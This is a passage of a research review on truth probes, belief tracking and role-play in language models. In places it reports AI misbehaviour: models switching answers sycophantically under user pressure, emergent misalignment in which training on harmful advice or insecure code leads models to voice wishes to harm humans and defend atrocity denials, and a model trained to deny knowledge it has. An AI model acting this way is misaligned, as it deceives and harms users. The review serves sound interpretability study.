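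In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic in a few worked examples. She dislikes capitalism, so she always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company. Otherwise she answered correctly. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted her wrong answer, though they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate. Farquhar and colleagues call this Alice's implicit opinion, but she may well know the right answers, so those probes followed what she would say, not necessarily what she believes.

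### What the preceding sentences change

*Truth-value judgment in language models* tested how much a truth probe's output depends on earlier text. In one task, the model read a school science question, then a supporting fact, then a proposed answer. The text called the supporting fact either correct or incorrect, as in 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect.' The table gives a Llama 2 7B probe's average outputs for correct answers. The probe was trained without any supporting facts.

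| Before the proposed answer, the text | Probe's probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| gives no supporting fact | 0.50 |
| calls a supporting fact correct | 0.75 |
| calls the same fact incorrect | 0.61 |

If a reader believed everything the text said, a supporting fact labeled incorrect would not make them more confident. A reader who relied only on their own knowledge of New York's winters would ignore the label, so the last two rows would be equal. The probe's output lies in between, as if the model treated the unnamed author as partly credible. In later layers, a version of the OLMo model trained to follow instructions depended more on the label than the version without that training.

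That reading is less convincing because irrelevant text also affects the probe. Replacing the supporting fact with an unrelated sentence shifted the same probe's output 85 per cent as much as the fact did, and random characters shifted it 89 per cent as much. Training with supporting facts in place reduced these figures to 56 and 43 per cent. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found that relevant context usually changes truth directions more than random context does.

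In another task, the statements described a picture that the model wasn't given, so only the text could establish whether "The children are wet" was true. Probes trained with a description present were up to 95 per cent accurate, so they must detect what follows from the passage as well as facts learned in training. When the experimenters moved Llama 2 13B's representation of a supporting fact towards "false" along the truth direction, the probability of answers that followed from that fact fell by up to ten percentage points. The model therefore uses this signal when it evaluates later statements. Doing so would help it predict text in which true statements tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a truth direction formed in a toy model trained on such text.

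Putting a question before the statement can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" before simple city statements, the direction was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statements. The question sets the model up to answer, so the probe may be partly detecting the upcoming "yes" or "no".

### One direction or many

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction and ethical conduct, and found that a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. Some researchers have instead concluded that models have several unrelated notions of truth, because probes transfer well in some studies and badly in others.

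The same probes failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 here. Chat training caused part of the failure. It lowered the corresponding figure for the 70-billion-parameter model from 0.74 to 0.62.

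But a model that switches its answer isn't necessarily lying. If a mathematician says the answer is A, that is a good reason to believe it, and a model that updated for that reason would be sincere when it answered A. The labels don't distinguish persuasion from flattery, so the low score could mean that truth probes miss this kind of lying, or that many of the "lies" were changes of mind.

Ying and colleagues also paired true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, and labeled the true statements as lies. Under those labels, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 and a probe for compliance with the instruction close to 1. The probes trained on ordinary truth again scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction. The instruction seems to have blurred the separation between true and false statements without reversing it.

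A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general truth direction exists. But it can't be a direction for factual truth if it also scores true statements as lies after the instruction to be dishonest. It may instead combine several narrower directions, which Ying and colleagues suggest could explain why steering along general directions works so badly. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along specialised directions raised the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. Both effects are small. Marks and Tegmark's were far larger, but their steering changed how a model labelled a statement already in the text, whereas Ying and colleagues were trying to change which answer a model would give from memory.

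There is better evidence for directions that track only one kind of truth. After removing the directions shared between data sets, Ying and colleagues could still train probes that were accurate on one kind of truth and near chance on the rest.

### After a user objects

If a truth direction tracked the facts, its reading of a wrong answer shouldn't rise just because the model repeats it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to tell a model's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, the score (between 0 and 1) changed as follows:

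| The user | The model's answer | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| asks again | stays wrong | +0.38 |
| objects and suggests a wrong answer | stays wrong | +0.27 |
| objects and suggests a wrong answer | goes from right to wrong | −0.35 |
| objects and gives the right answer | goes from wrong to right | +0.64 |

A signal for truth would explain the last two rows but not the first two. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the model's current answer. After users objected and suggested a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

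A general upward drift in scores on second answers would also produce the pattern in the first row, because the right answers already scored close to 1 and had no room to rise. When the user asked again, the average rise over all 200 questions was 0.15, and the 81 answers that stayed wrong account for practically all of it. On questions that the probe hadn't been trained on, the rise held up in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B but not in four other models.

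Tran's comparison with other measures of confidence is more informative. When the user simply asked again, Qwen's stated confidence fell by 0.10, while the likelihood of its answer rose by 0.14. The probability it gave to "true" when asked about its own answer hardly changed, so these measures can't all reflect one underlying belief.

### Whether the signal amounts to belief

Beyond the failures on negation, Levinstein and Herrmann raised the deeper objection that even if models have beliefs, a probe can't identify them by logical consistency alone, because other properties are consistent too. For example, negating or rewording a statement affects "most scientists accept this" much as it affects "this is true". Their later conditions for calling an internal state a belief require considerably more than consistency: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model.

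Those conditions exclude several rival readings. A signal for likely wording fails the coherence condition, since "not" doesn't reliably reverse it, and information the model never uses fails the use condition. But a signal for informed opinion could meet all four conditions if informed people are right about the test questions. Excluding it requires claims on which the model's settled answer differs from the majority view in its training text, and such claims are hard to find.

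Existing truth directions do best on accuracy, and steering experiments give some evidence that models use them. Whether they are uniform across domains is disputed. Ying and colleagues object that poor transfer shows only that a particular probe missed the general direction, not that there isn't one. This is logically correct, but it makes the general direction hard to refute, because any failure to transfer can be attributed to the probe.

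The same defence can be made for coherence, where the evidence is worst. *Truth-value judgment in language models* concludes that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to the models. It used several probing methods, so a flaw in any single one is a less likely explanation for the incoherence, though people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. It also measured the probabilities that Llama 2 7B itself gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect". Unrelated sentences shifted these probabilities 90 per cent as much as relevant ones did, and random characters shifted them 96 per cent as much, so in that model, at least, the incoherence isn't only in the probes.

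## How models keep a character's belief apart from the facts

A truth direction indicates whether a statement is true, but following a story about a mistaken person, such as Dana with last winter's leaflet, also requires keeping track of what that person believes. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people think, and they have tested children for it since the 1980s with stories much like Dana's. Researchers have also used these stories with language models, at first to see whether the models answer correctly and more recently to find out how they do it.

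### Stories about mistaken people

In the test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave, and then someone else moves it. The child has to set aside where the object really is to say where the character thinks it is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories of this kind, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

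Tomer Ullman found that small changes could undo such successes. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to take into account that the character could now see the popcorn. Models that reason in writing before they answer do better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), Claude got full marks in ten of fourteen modified conditions with reasoning and in only four without it. But the models' reasoning sometimes identified the story as a classic false-belief test, and a model that recognises the test may give the expected answer without working it out.

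Two shortcuts also inflate scores. A model can repeat whatever the text mentioned last (recency) or the only candidate answer the text mentions (copying). Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, wrote stories that expose both. Suppose Anna paints a cup blue, then Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Carol should think the cup is blue. A model that always repeats the last colour gets this wrong but gets the same story right if Ben paints first, so it scores 50 per cent overall, with a gap of 100 points between the two orders. Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, scored 87 per cent with a gap of 28 points, so it must have been almost perfect when Anna painted last and right only about 73 per cent of the time when she painted first. Three models with about 7 billion parameters passed in either order.

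Steele and colleagues tested for copying by asking what one character thinks another character thinks. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 94 per cent of these questions correctly when the story named one colour, and 28 per cent when it named two.

### Noor's milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) made an early attempt to find both a character's view and an all-knowing observer's view inside a model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They gave Mistral 7B the story, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." They then trained probes on the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. Some probes had to predict whether the statement was true from the observer's point of view, and others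 whether it was true from Noor's.

Many heads revealed the observer's view. Most were no better than chance on Noor's view, but a small group in the middle layers reached more than 80 per cent accuracy. The two views differ whenever Noor misses the swap, so these middle-layer heads pass the dissociation test as well as the readability test.

Zhu and colleagues also steered the heads towards "true for Noor, false for the observer". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on stories with a false belief and fell from 95 to 85 per cent on stories with a true one. Steering in random directions changed little. The share of stories Mistral got right in both versions rose from 31 to 58 per cent. The steering was the same for both versions, so it can't have supplied the information that distinguished them. Mistral probably already represented whether Noor saw the swap, but gave too much weight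 to the facts.

Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that models' representations of belief were structured but easily disturbed by changes to the prompt, though editing the activations could correct the model's answers. Steele and colleagues report that Bortoletto's group also found a signal for the facts in the earliest layers and one for the character's belief only from the middle layers. Neither group explained how a model works out the belief from the story.

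### Looking back through the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process in Llama 3 70B, with further tests on two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

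1. It gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, a code for whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the jar and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's and the cup's IDs beside the coffee's own. The copies work as an address.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it copies their IDs to the last token as a pointer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses in the story, finds the match at "coffee" and brings back the ID "second drink".
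4. It uses "second drink" as a new pointer, finds the word that carries this ID and brings "coffee" forward as its answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The arrangement suits a model that processes text in one direction. The question comes after the story, so the model stores addresses with any information in the story that might be needed later.

The best evidence that the last token holds a drink's position in the story before it holds the drink itself comes from a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The experimenters copied the last token's activations from this story into the original, layer by layer. Between layers 34 and 52, this changed the answer from coffee to beer, which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer there, and doesn't appear in the second story. The copied activations therefore held "first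 drink", since the model would have answered tea if they had held the drink itself. After layer 56, the answer changed to tea, so by then the token held the drink.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. When a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates an ID for that relation at that sentence and later uses it to give Bob access to what Carla knows. The experimenters took a story in which Bob couldn't see Carla and copied in activations from one in which he could. Copying them at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink only up to layer 23, and copying them at the question did so only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when activations were copied at both places, as expected if an address and a pointer have to match. It is less certain exactly what this lookback retrieves, because with only two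 characters several codes would have the same effect.

In these stories, each drink stays where someone poured it. Bob may not know what the cup contains, but he never has a false belief about it, so a record of who handled what is enough to answer every question. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism with stories from BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters do hold false beliefs. Their finding doesn't settle how a model switches between what Noor believes about the milk and what is true when the text includes both.

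### A shared store and separate selectors

Steele and colleagues studied this switch with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The two clauses come in random order and each text mentions both colours, so picking the most recent colour or simply copying one doesn't help.

Their method is an interchange intervention restricted to a few directions:

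new activations = h + P(d − h)

Here h is the list of activations in the text under study, and d is the corresponding list from a donor text with a different colour. P keeps only the part of a list that lies along the chosen directions, so the rest of h stays the same. Training picks the directions that best change the answer to the donor's colour, without changing the model.

The researchers trained one set of directions to change the colour that the model attributes to Anna's belief. The same directions changed its answers about the real cup nearly as much. Averaged over this test and its reverse, the effect on the untrained question was 95 per cent of the effect on the trained one in Qwen2.5 14B, 89 per cent in Mistral 7B and 87 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. The models therefore appear to represent a believed colour and a real colour in the same format. Steele and colleagues call this a slot,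 although the model reads the value again from the text whenever a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a single location.

Models keep inferred beliefs in much the same store as stated ones. If the text says only that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue and missed a later coat of red, the model must infer her belief from what she saw. In models without chat training, directions trained on either kind of belief changed the other at 74 to 97 per cent of full strength. However, the two kinds of belief enter the store differently. Changing which painter Anna saw reversed an inferred belief in about 99 per cent of cases, but a remark about what she could see almost never altered a belief the text had stated outright.

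Steele and colleagues found that activations at the end of the question determine whether the model reports the true colour or the colour a character believes. In their example, a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, and models usually complete "The cup is" with the true colour, red. The researchers took a separate text in which somebody believes that, say, a bowl is green, and copied a few directions of its activations into the last token of "The cup is". The answer changed to blue, the colour in Anna's belief, in every case and every model. It would have been green if those directions had carried a colour. Copying directions from a text about a bowl's actual colour likewise switched answers about Anna's belief to the true colour of the cup.

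These selectors, or "routers", are separate for belief and reality. Using the wrong one produced at most 28 per cent of the right one's effect, under a limit of 30 per cent that the researchers had set before they tested Mistral and OLMo. They then deleted each selector from the activations while the model answered normally:

| Model | Question | Correct normally | Correct without the matching selector |
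|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | What Anna thinks | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | What is true | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | What Anna thinks | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | What is true | 77% | 2% |

Deleting random directions, or the selector from the wrong position, made little difference. The models therefore rely on the selector directions in ordinary use, which a successful swap alone would not have shown. Deleting the selector for reality moved the answers towards Anna's colour, so models do not simply default to the facts when nothing points to a belief. Deletion is an imprecise test, however, because it sets part of the activations to zero, and later layers may process that zero as a signal for the other kind of question.

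### A perfect probe and a missing tag

One of Steele and colleagues' results seems to contradict the rest. In the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe at the colour word identified with 100 per cent accuracy whether the word described Anna's belief or reality, in every layer from 1 to 28. Yet the directions that control the colour at that word work equally well for belief and reality.

A toy model with two numbers at each colour word shows how both results can be true. The first number is +1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is +1 in a clause about belief and −1 in a clause about reality. Blue in Anna's clause is then (1, 1), and red in the other clause is (−1, −1). Swapping the first number changes the colour the model reports, whichever question it is answering, so training finds that number. A probe that separates belief from reality finds the second number and makes no errors. Attention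 can easily carry the belief context to the word "blue" because it comes after "Anna believes".

Later layers probably use that context. A selector specifies only that the question concerns Anna's belief, so something in the text must connect blue with Anna and red with reality. The second number in the toy model could be that connection. It would then be the kind of address that Prakash and colleagues describe, and the selector would be its pointer. Steele and colleagues consider the selector close to such a pointer but haven't tested the match. One test would be to swap only the second number between the two colour words. If it is an address, the model should then answer that Anna thinks the cup is red and that it is really blue. Without that experiment, the claim that the separation "lives in routing" may describe only half of the mechanism.

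The evidence comes from models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, tested with a few sentence templates and a handful of colours, though the shared store also appeared when materials replaced colours. Models without chat training needed worked examples before they answered reliably. One control failed in the Qwen models. Adding the belief selector to a question that was already about belief disrupted some answers, when it should have changed nothing. The selector carried over from "believes" to "reckons" and "is convinced", so it probably doesn't just detect one verb, but the researchers checked this in only one model.

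### Paintings and old photographs

Models may use one mechanism to keep reality apart from both beliefs and other contexts. For example, a cup may be blue in reality but green in a painting, in a dream or yesterday. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion paper, tested this in three models of about 3 billion parameters. Directions trained to switch between reality and one kind of context also worked for others, including belief, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations, at 71 to 89 per cent of full strength. Belief didn't stand out from the rest. The models' small size is a weakness, because in the paper on belief Qwen2.5 3B couldn't reliably keep track of both a belief and a conflicting fact.

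Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models, mainly Qwen2.5 14B. They compared false beliefs with false photographs, such as a picture of a room in which someone has since moved the furniture. A group of attention heads in the middle layers responded when a belief or photograph differed from the present state of the world. Other heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The researchers do not rule out additional processing specific to belief. But if the general mechanism accounts for most of the model's performance, a model can answer correctly about Noor in much the way it answers about an outdated photograph. Representing sincerity and competence, which photographs don't have, would require more than this mechanism.

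### Belief heads or copying heads

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, argue that some heads do specialise in belief. They built a team of AI agents that proposes and runs experiments on other models, and the agents studied Pythia, a family of small open models. A typical prompt has James believe that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. It then asks either where James thinks the final is or where it really is. Accuracy in Pythia 1B changed as follows when the agents switched off particular heads:

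| Heads switched off | What James thinks | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One head in layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Switching off random heads had little effect, and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. The damage is therefore specific to these heads, but that doesn't mean they represent belief. The prompt mentions Los Angeles and never New Jersey, so a model can answer the question about James by copying. The head in layer 4 may only copy from the prompt, and the other three may suppress copying so that the model can answer with a remembered fact. That would explain why the score for James became perfect without them.

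Pythia 1B's training history also fits this reading. The model was already good at reporting James's belief after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, while its answers about the facts improved later and more gradually. A prompt that mentioned both cities, as Steele and colleagues' texts mention both colours, would help distinguish a belief head from a copying head.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

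Larger models often fail to confirm that a user holds a belief when that belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. In one task, a user says that they believe cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The answer is yes, whatever the medical facts. In the original tests, models confirmed 92.1 per cent of users' true beliefs but only 54.4 per cent of their false ones. When the false belief was James's or Mary's instead of the user's, models confirmed it 80.7 per cent of the time.

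The version that the team published in 2025 covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) divides them at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024:

| Effect of the belief being false | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe that…" | 38.6% less likely to acknowledge it | 34.3% less likely |
| "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% lower accuracy | 1.6% lower accuracy |

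The newer models rarely made the mistake about Mary, so they could evidently keep a false belief apart from the facts. When users stated a false belief of their own, the models tended to correct it instead of acknowledging that the user held it. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the study, gives the example of a user who believes that humans use only 10 per cent of their brains. He says that ChatGPT won't confirm that the user believes this and explains that it is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a consistent picture of the user. But a chatbot could have such a picture and still correct the user, because its training encourages accuracy. Its answers alone can't show whether it has one. Researchers would have to look for the user's belief in the model's activations while it corrects the error.

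Later models don't clearly do better. Wang and colleagues gave three of them multiple-choice questions about beliefs that contradict well-known facts, after removing questions on which a model didn't know the fact. All three answered at least 99.6 per cent of the factual questions correctly. GPT-5.4 answered 49 per cent of the belief questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69 per cent. The team doesn't give separate scores for "I believe" and "James believes". In their main data, a third of the belief questions are in the first person. If the same was true here, a model that got all of those wrong and the rest right would score 67 per cent, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have got some questions about James or Mary wrong.

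That is hard to reconcile with the 1.6 per cent in KaBLE, though the wording of the multiple-choice questions may account for part of the difference. It contrasts even more sharply with Steele and colleagues' painted-cup test, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes about what Carol thinks. The errors appear when a belief contradicts something the model learned in training, and no model learned the colour of an invented cup. A mechanism found with cups may therefore work less well on the false claims that matter most in practice.

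### Stories with a narrator to trust

In the story of Anna's cup, "in reality it is red" is also a claim, made by an unnamed narrator with no track record. The model is supposed to accept it completely and to give Anna's belief no weight as evidence about the cup. The experimenters have already decided how far to trust each source, so the model only has to keep track of who thinks what.

Suppose there is no narrator, Anna says the cup is blue, Ben says it is red, and it must be one or the other. A model with the mechanism described above can report both opinions, but to work out the cup's colour it also needs to know how often each speaker is right. If Anna is right 19 times in 20 and Ben 4 times in 20, their errors are independent, and neither colour was more likely beforehand, the probability that the cup is blue is about 99 per cent. If their records are swapped, the cup is almost certainly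 red, even though Anna's and Ben's beliefs haven't changed.

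## Whether a model playing a character comes to represent its beliefs as true

In a story about Anna, who thinks her red cup is blue, the model describes someone else's belief. If the prompt instead begins "You are Anna", the model has to speak as the believer, so it answers "blue" when asked about the cup, even if the text makes clear that the cup is red. Unlike a model that only describes Anna's belief, it may never need the real colour again. The truth direction could still mark "the cup is blue" as false while the model represents Anna's opinion separately, or it could come to mark "the cup is blue" as true.

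### Role-play and persona selection

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a character. The model continues the dialogue to fit the part described at the start, and that part changes as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have chosen an object but has only given answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player regenerates the final reveal, the object may be different. Similarly, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far. They describe this as role-play "all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters.

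On this view, a model has no beliefs to contradict, but the characters it plays can still be mistaken or dishonest. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions, as an honest person would have in 2018. Shanahan and colleagues suggest repeating the question to distinguish honest mistakes from inventions and lies. An invented answer varies between attempts, while an honest character's mistake stays the same. A deceptive character's answer depends on the listener. For example, a car dealer may lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

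Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, add an account of training. Learning to predict text teaches a model many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the example answers x with y, then:

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona answers x with y

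Suppose a malicious Assistant persona starts with a weight of 0.01 and gives harmful medical advice 90 per cent of the time, while a well-meaning one starts with 0.99 and does so 1 per cent of the time. After one example of harmful advice, multiplying each weight by its rate gives 0.009 and 0.0099, so the malicious persona's share rises from 1 to 48 per cent. This shift would explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm humans.

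Neither theory makes a prediction about truth directions, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model represents its characters explicitly. But if the model has no voice of its own behind the characters, one might expect the truth direction to follow whichever character is speaking. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, who can have a character say that water boils at 50°C while knowing that this is false. A truth direction that reflected the author's knowledge would therefore not change during role-play, while one that reflected the Assistant's beliefs could change with the Assistant.

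In their example, Alice's knowledge runs to 2025 and Bob's only to 2020. Developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know. Both would give the same denial, but a signal for the speaker's own belief would mark only Alice's as false.

### Fifteen people from the past

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had Claude write 120 false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. Another 120 false statements covered similar topics, but the persona would have rejected them. Because both sets are false, a probe for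 factual truth should not score one set higher than the other.

They changed the models in five ways:

- **System prompt:** a standing instruction describes the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- **Biographical examples:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life come before the test, without giving the name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** further training uses 300 answers written in character.
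- **Character training:** the model learns to prefer in-character answers that follow a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trains on the character's accounts of itself.
- **Emergent misalignment:** the model trains on harmful medical advice, with no historical character involved.

The researchers trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and applied it to the last token of each test statement, which they placed in a user's message. For models whose weights had changed, they retrained the probe and set its scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also had each model assert a false claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. Llama 3.3 70B gave these results:

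| Training | Probe result | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe results aren't quite comparable. The +0.05 is how far the era's false beliefs moved towards "true", and the +0.28 is the same measure for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The +0.124 is how much further the believed statements moved than the rejected ones. This difference also depends on the method. At a later layer it was +0.201, but only +0.04 with the original model's probe, and +0.39 when the researchers kept that probe's direction and reset its scale. Character training probably does move the truth signal in this model, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

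Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than what it would defend. The model answered 98 per cent of questions about its identity in character, yet usually gave up the era's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the role. It defended 65 per cent of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it wasn't simply giving way to pressure. It defended only 0.5 per cent of the false statements that the character would have rejected. The model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, with the rate rising from about 7 per cent at one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent at one above, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

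The misaligned model's behaviour is harder to interpret, because it defended false claims at high rates on every subject, including basic geography, where its probe scores had risen by only 0.01. Much of the 56 per cent may therefore reflect a general tendency to defend whatever it has just said. The probe scores are more informative, because they shifted by 0.29 for denials of atrocities and hardly at all for ordinary facts. Training Llama on an equal number of examples in the voice of Ada Lovelace produced a shift of +0.17, against +0.44 for harmful medical advice, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

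Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning steers the model toward a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment changes its worldview. The persona selection model doesn't obviously predict this difference, since it treats both as selecting a persona. The set-up may matter more, because the fine-tuned Darwin still has a system prompt telling it to be Darwin, whereas the misaligned model makes its false claims as its ordinary self. By this report's definition, those claims are its new default beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that training can change default beliefs, but not whether a persona's belief can exist alongside a different default belief.

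### A large gap made of falling scores

A system prompt alone seems to have a much bigger effect. At layer 56 of Llama, it opened a gap of +0.86 between the era's false beliefs and the false statements it rejected, and the gap was positive for all fifteen personas. The gap compares two changes:

gap = change for believed statements − change for rejected statements

Scores for individual kinds of statement, which the researchers give for layer 30, show where such a gap comes from:

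| Statements | Change under the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 |
| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −1.88 |
| False, but believed at the time | −0.91 |

The gap here is −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. Believed statements score lower than before, but they fell less than the others. Chat formatting shifts every statement's score, so Sturgeon and colleagues compare changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. The gap is in the probe's raw units, so +0.86 doesn't mean the statements moved 86 per cent of the way from false to true. Persona fine-tuning has a raw gap of +0.93, but its gap is less than 0.04 in either direction with a retrained probe on the scale from 0 to 1.

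The table is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than as a measurement. The probe was trained on plain text, and at layer 30 it does no better than chance at distinguishing true from false statements in chat format. At layer 56 its AUROC is 0.92, so that layer's +0.86 is more trustworthy.

Much of the effect in Llama doesn't depend on the particular character. Thirty-two facts about a persona's life produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, facts from the other personas' lives produced +0.67, and encyclopedia facts produced +0.33. Biographies of any historical figures may make old theories look slightly more acceptable. In the smaller Qwen3 8B, however, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

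Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate believed from rejected statements, and it was 95.2 per cent accurate. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003), so pushing activations along this "endorsement" direction would barely change the truth score. The truth probe therefore can't just be a detector of what people of the time would have said.

It is less clear whether the endorsement direction represents a persona's belief. Claude wrote the believed statements when asked for superseded theories and common misconceptions, and the rejected ones when asked for invented events and already exposed errors. A probe could therefore learn to recognise a superseded theory without any information about Darwin. A better test would keep the statement the same and change the persona. A medieval astronomer would believe "The Sun travels around the Earth"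 but Darwin would not, so if the direction represents belief, the statement's endorsement score should fall when the prompt switches from the astronomer to Darwin.

### A conversation that reverses the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and applied a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised the results as a margin:

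margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

A negative margin means the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than right ones. Anything that lowers all the scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

In a warm-up experiment, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the reverse of the truth. After two worked examples the margin turned negative, even for basic science. A probe that had learned to detect the expected answer would do this, so the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data, labelled according to the facts. They then replayed two longer conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma's own accuracy changed as follows:

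| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The improved probe's margins followed the same pattern, holding up fairly well for general facts but turning negative for the subject of each conversation. The consciousness result depends on the disputable assumption that "no" is the factual answer when someone asks a model whether it has experiences. The chakras result is less open to this objection.

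When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. After the chakras conversation, a user told Gemma that it had been under evaluation and asked it to review its answers. The replayed reply criticised those answers, and the margin moved part of the way back towards the facts. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing at the moment, not a lasting change in what it knows. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

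### Why the results differ

Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used prompts and Lampinen and colleagues used conversations, but length alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in their results. The argument between the two copies changed the margin with each turn, while a long science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) reports that even one short, harmless instruction to adopt a viewpoint reorganises many of a model's representations in a direction that matches the ideology.

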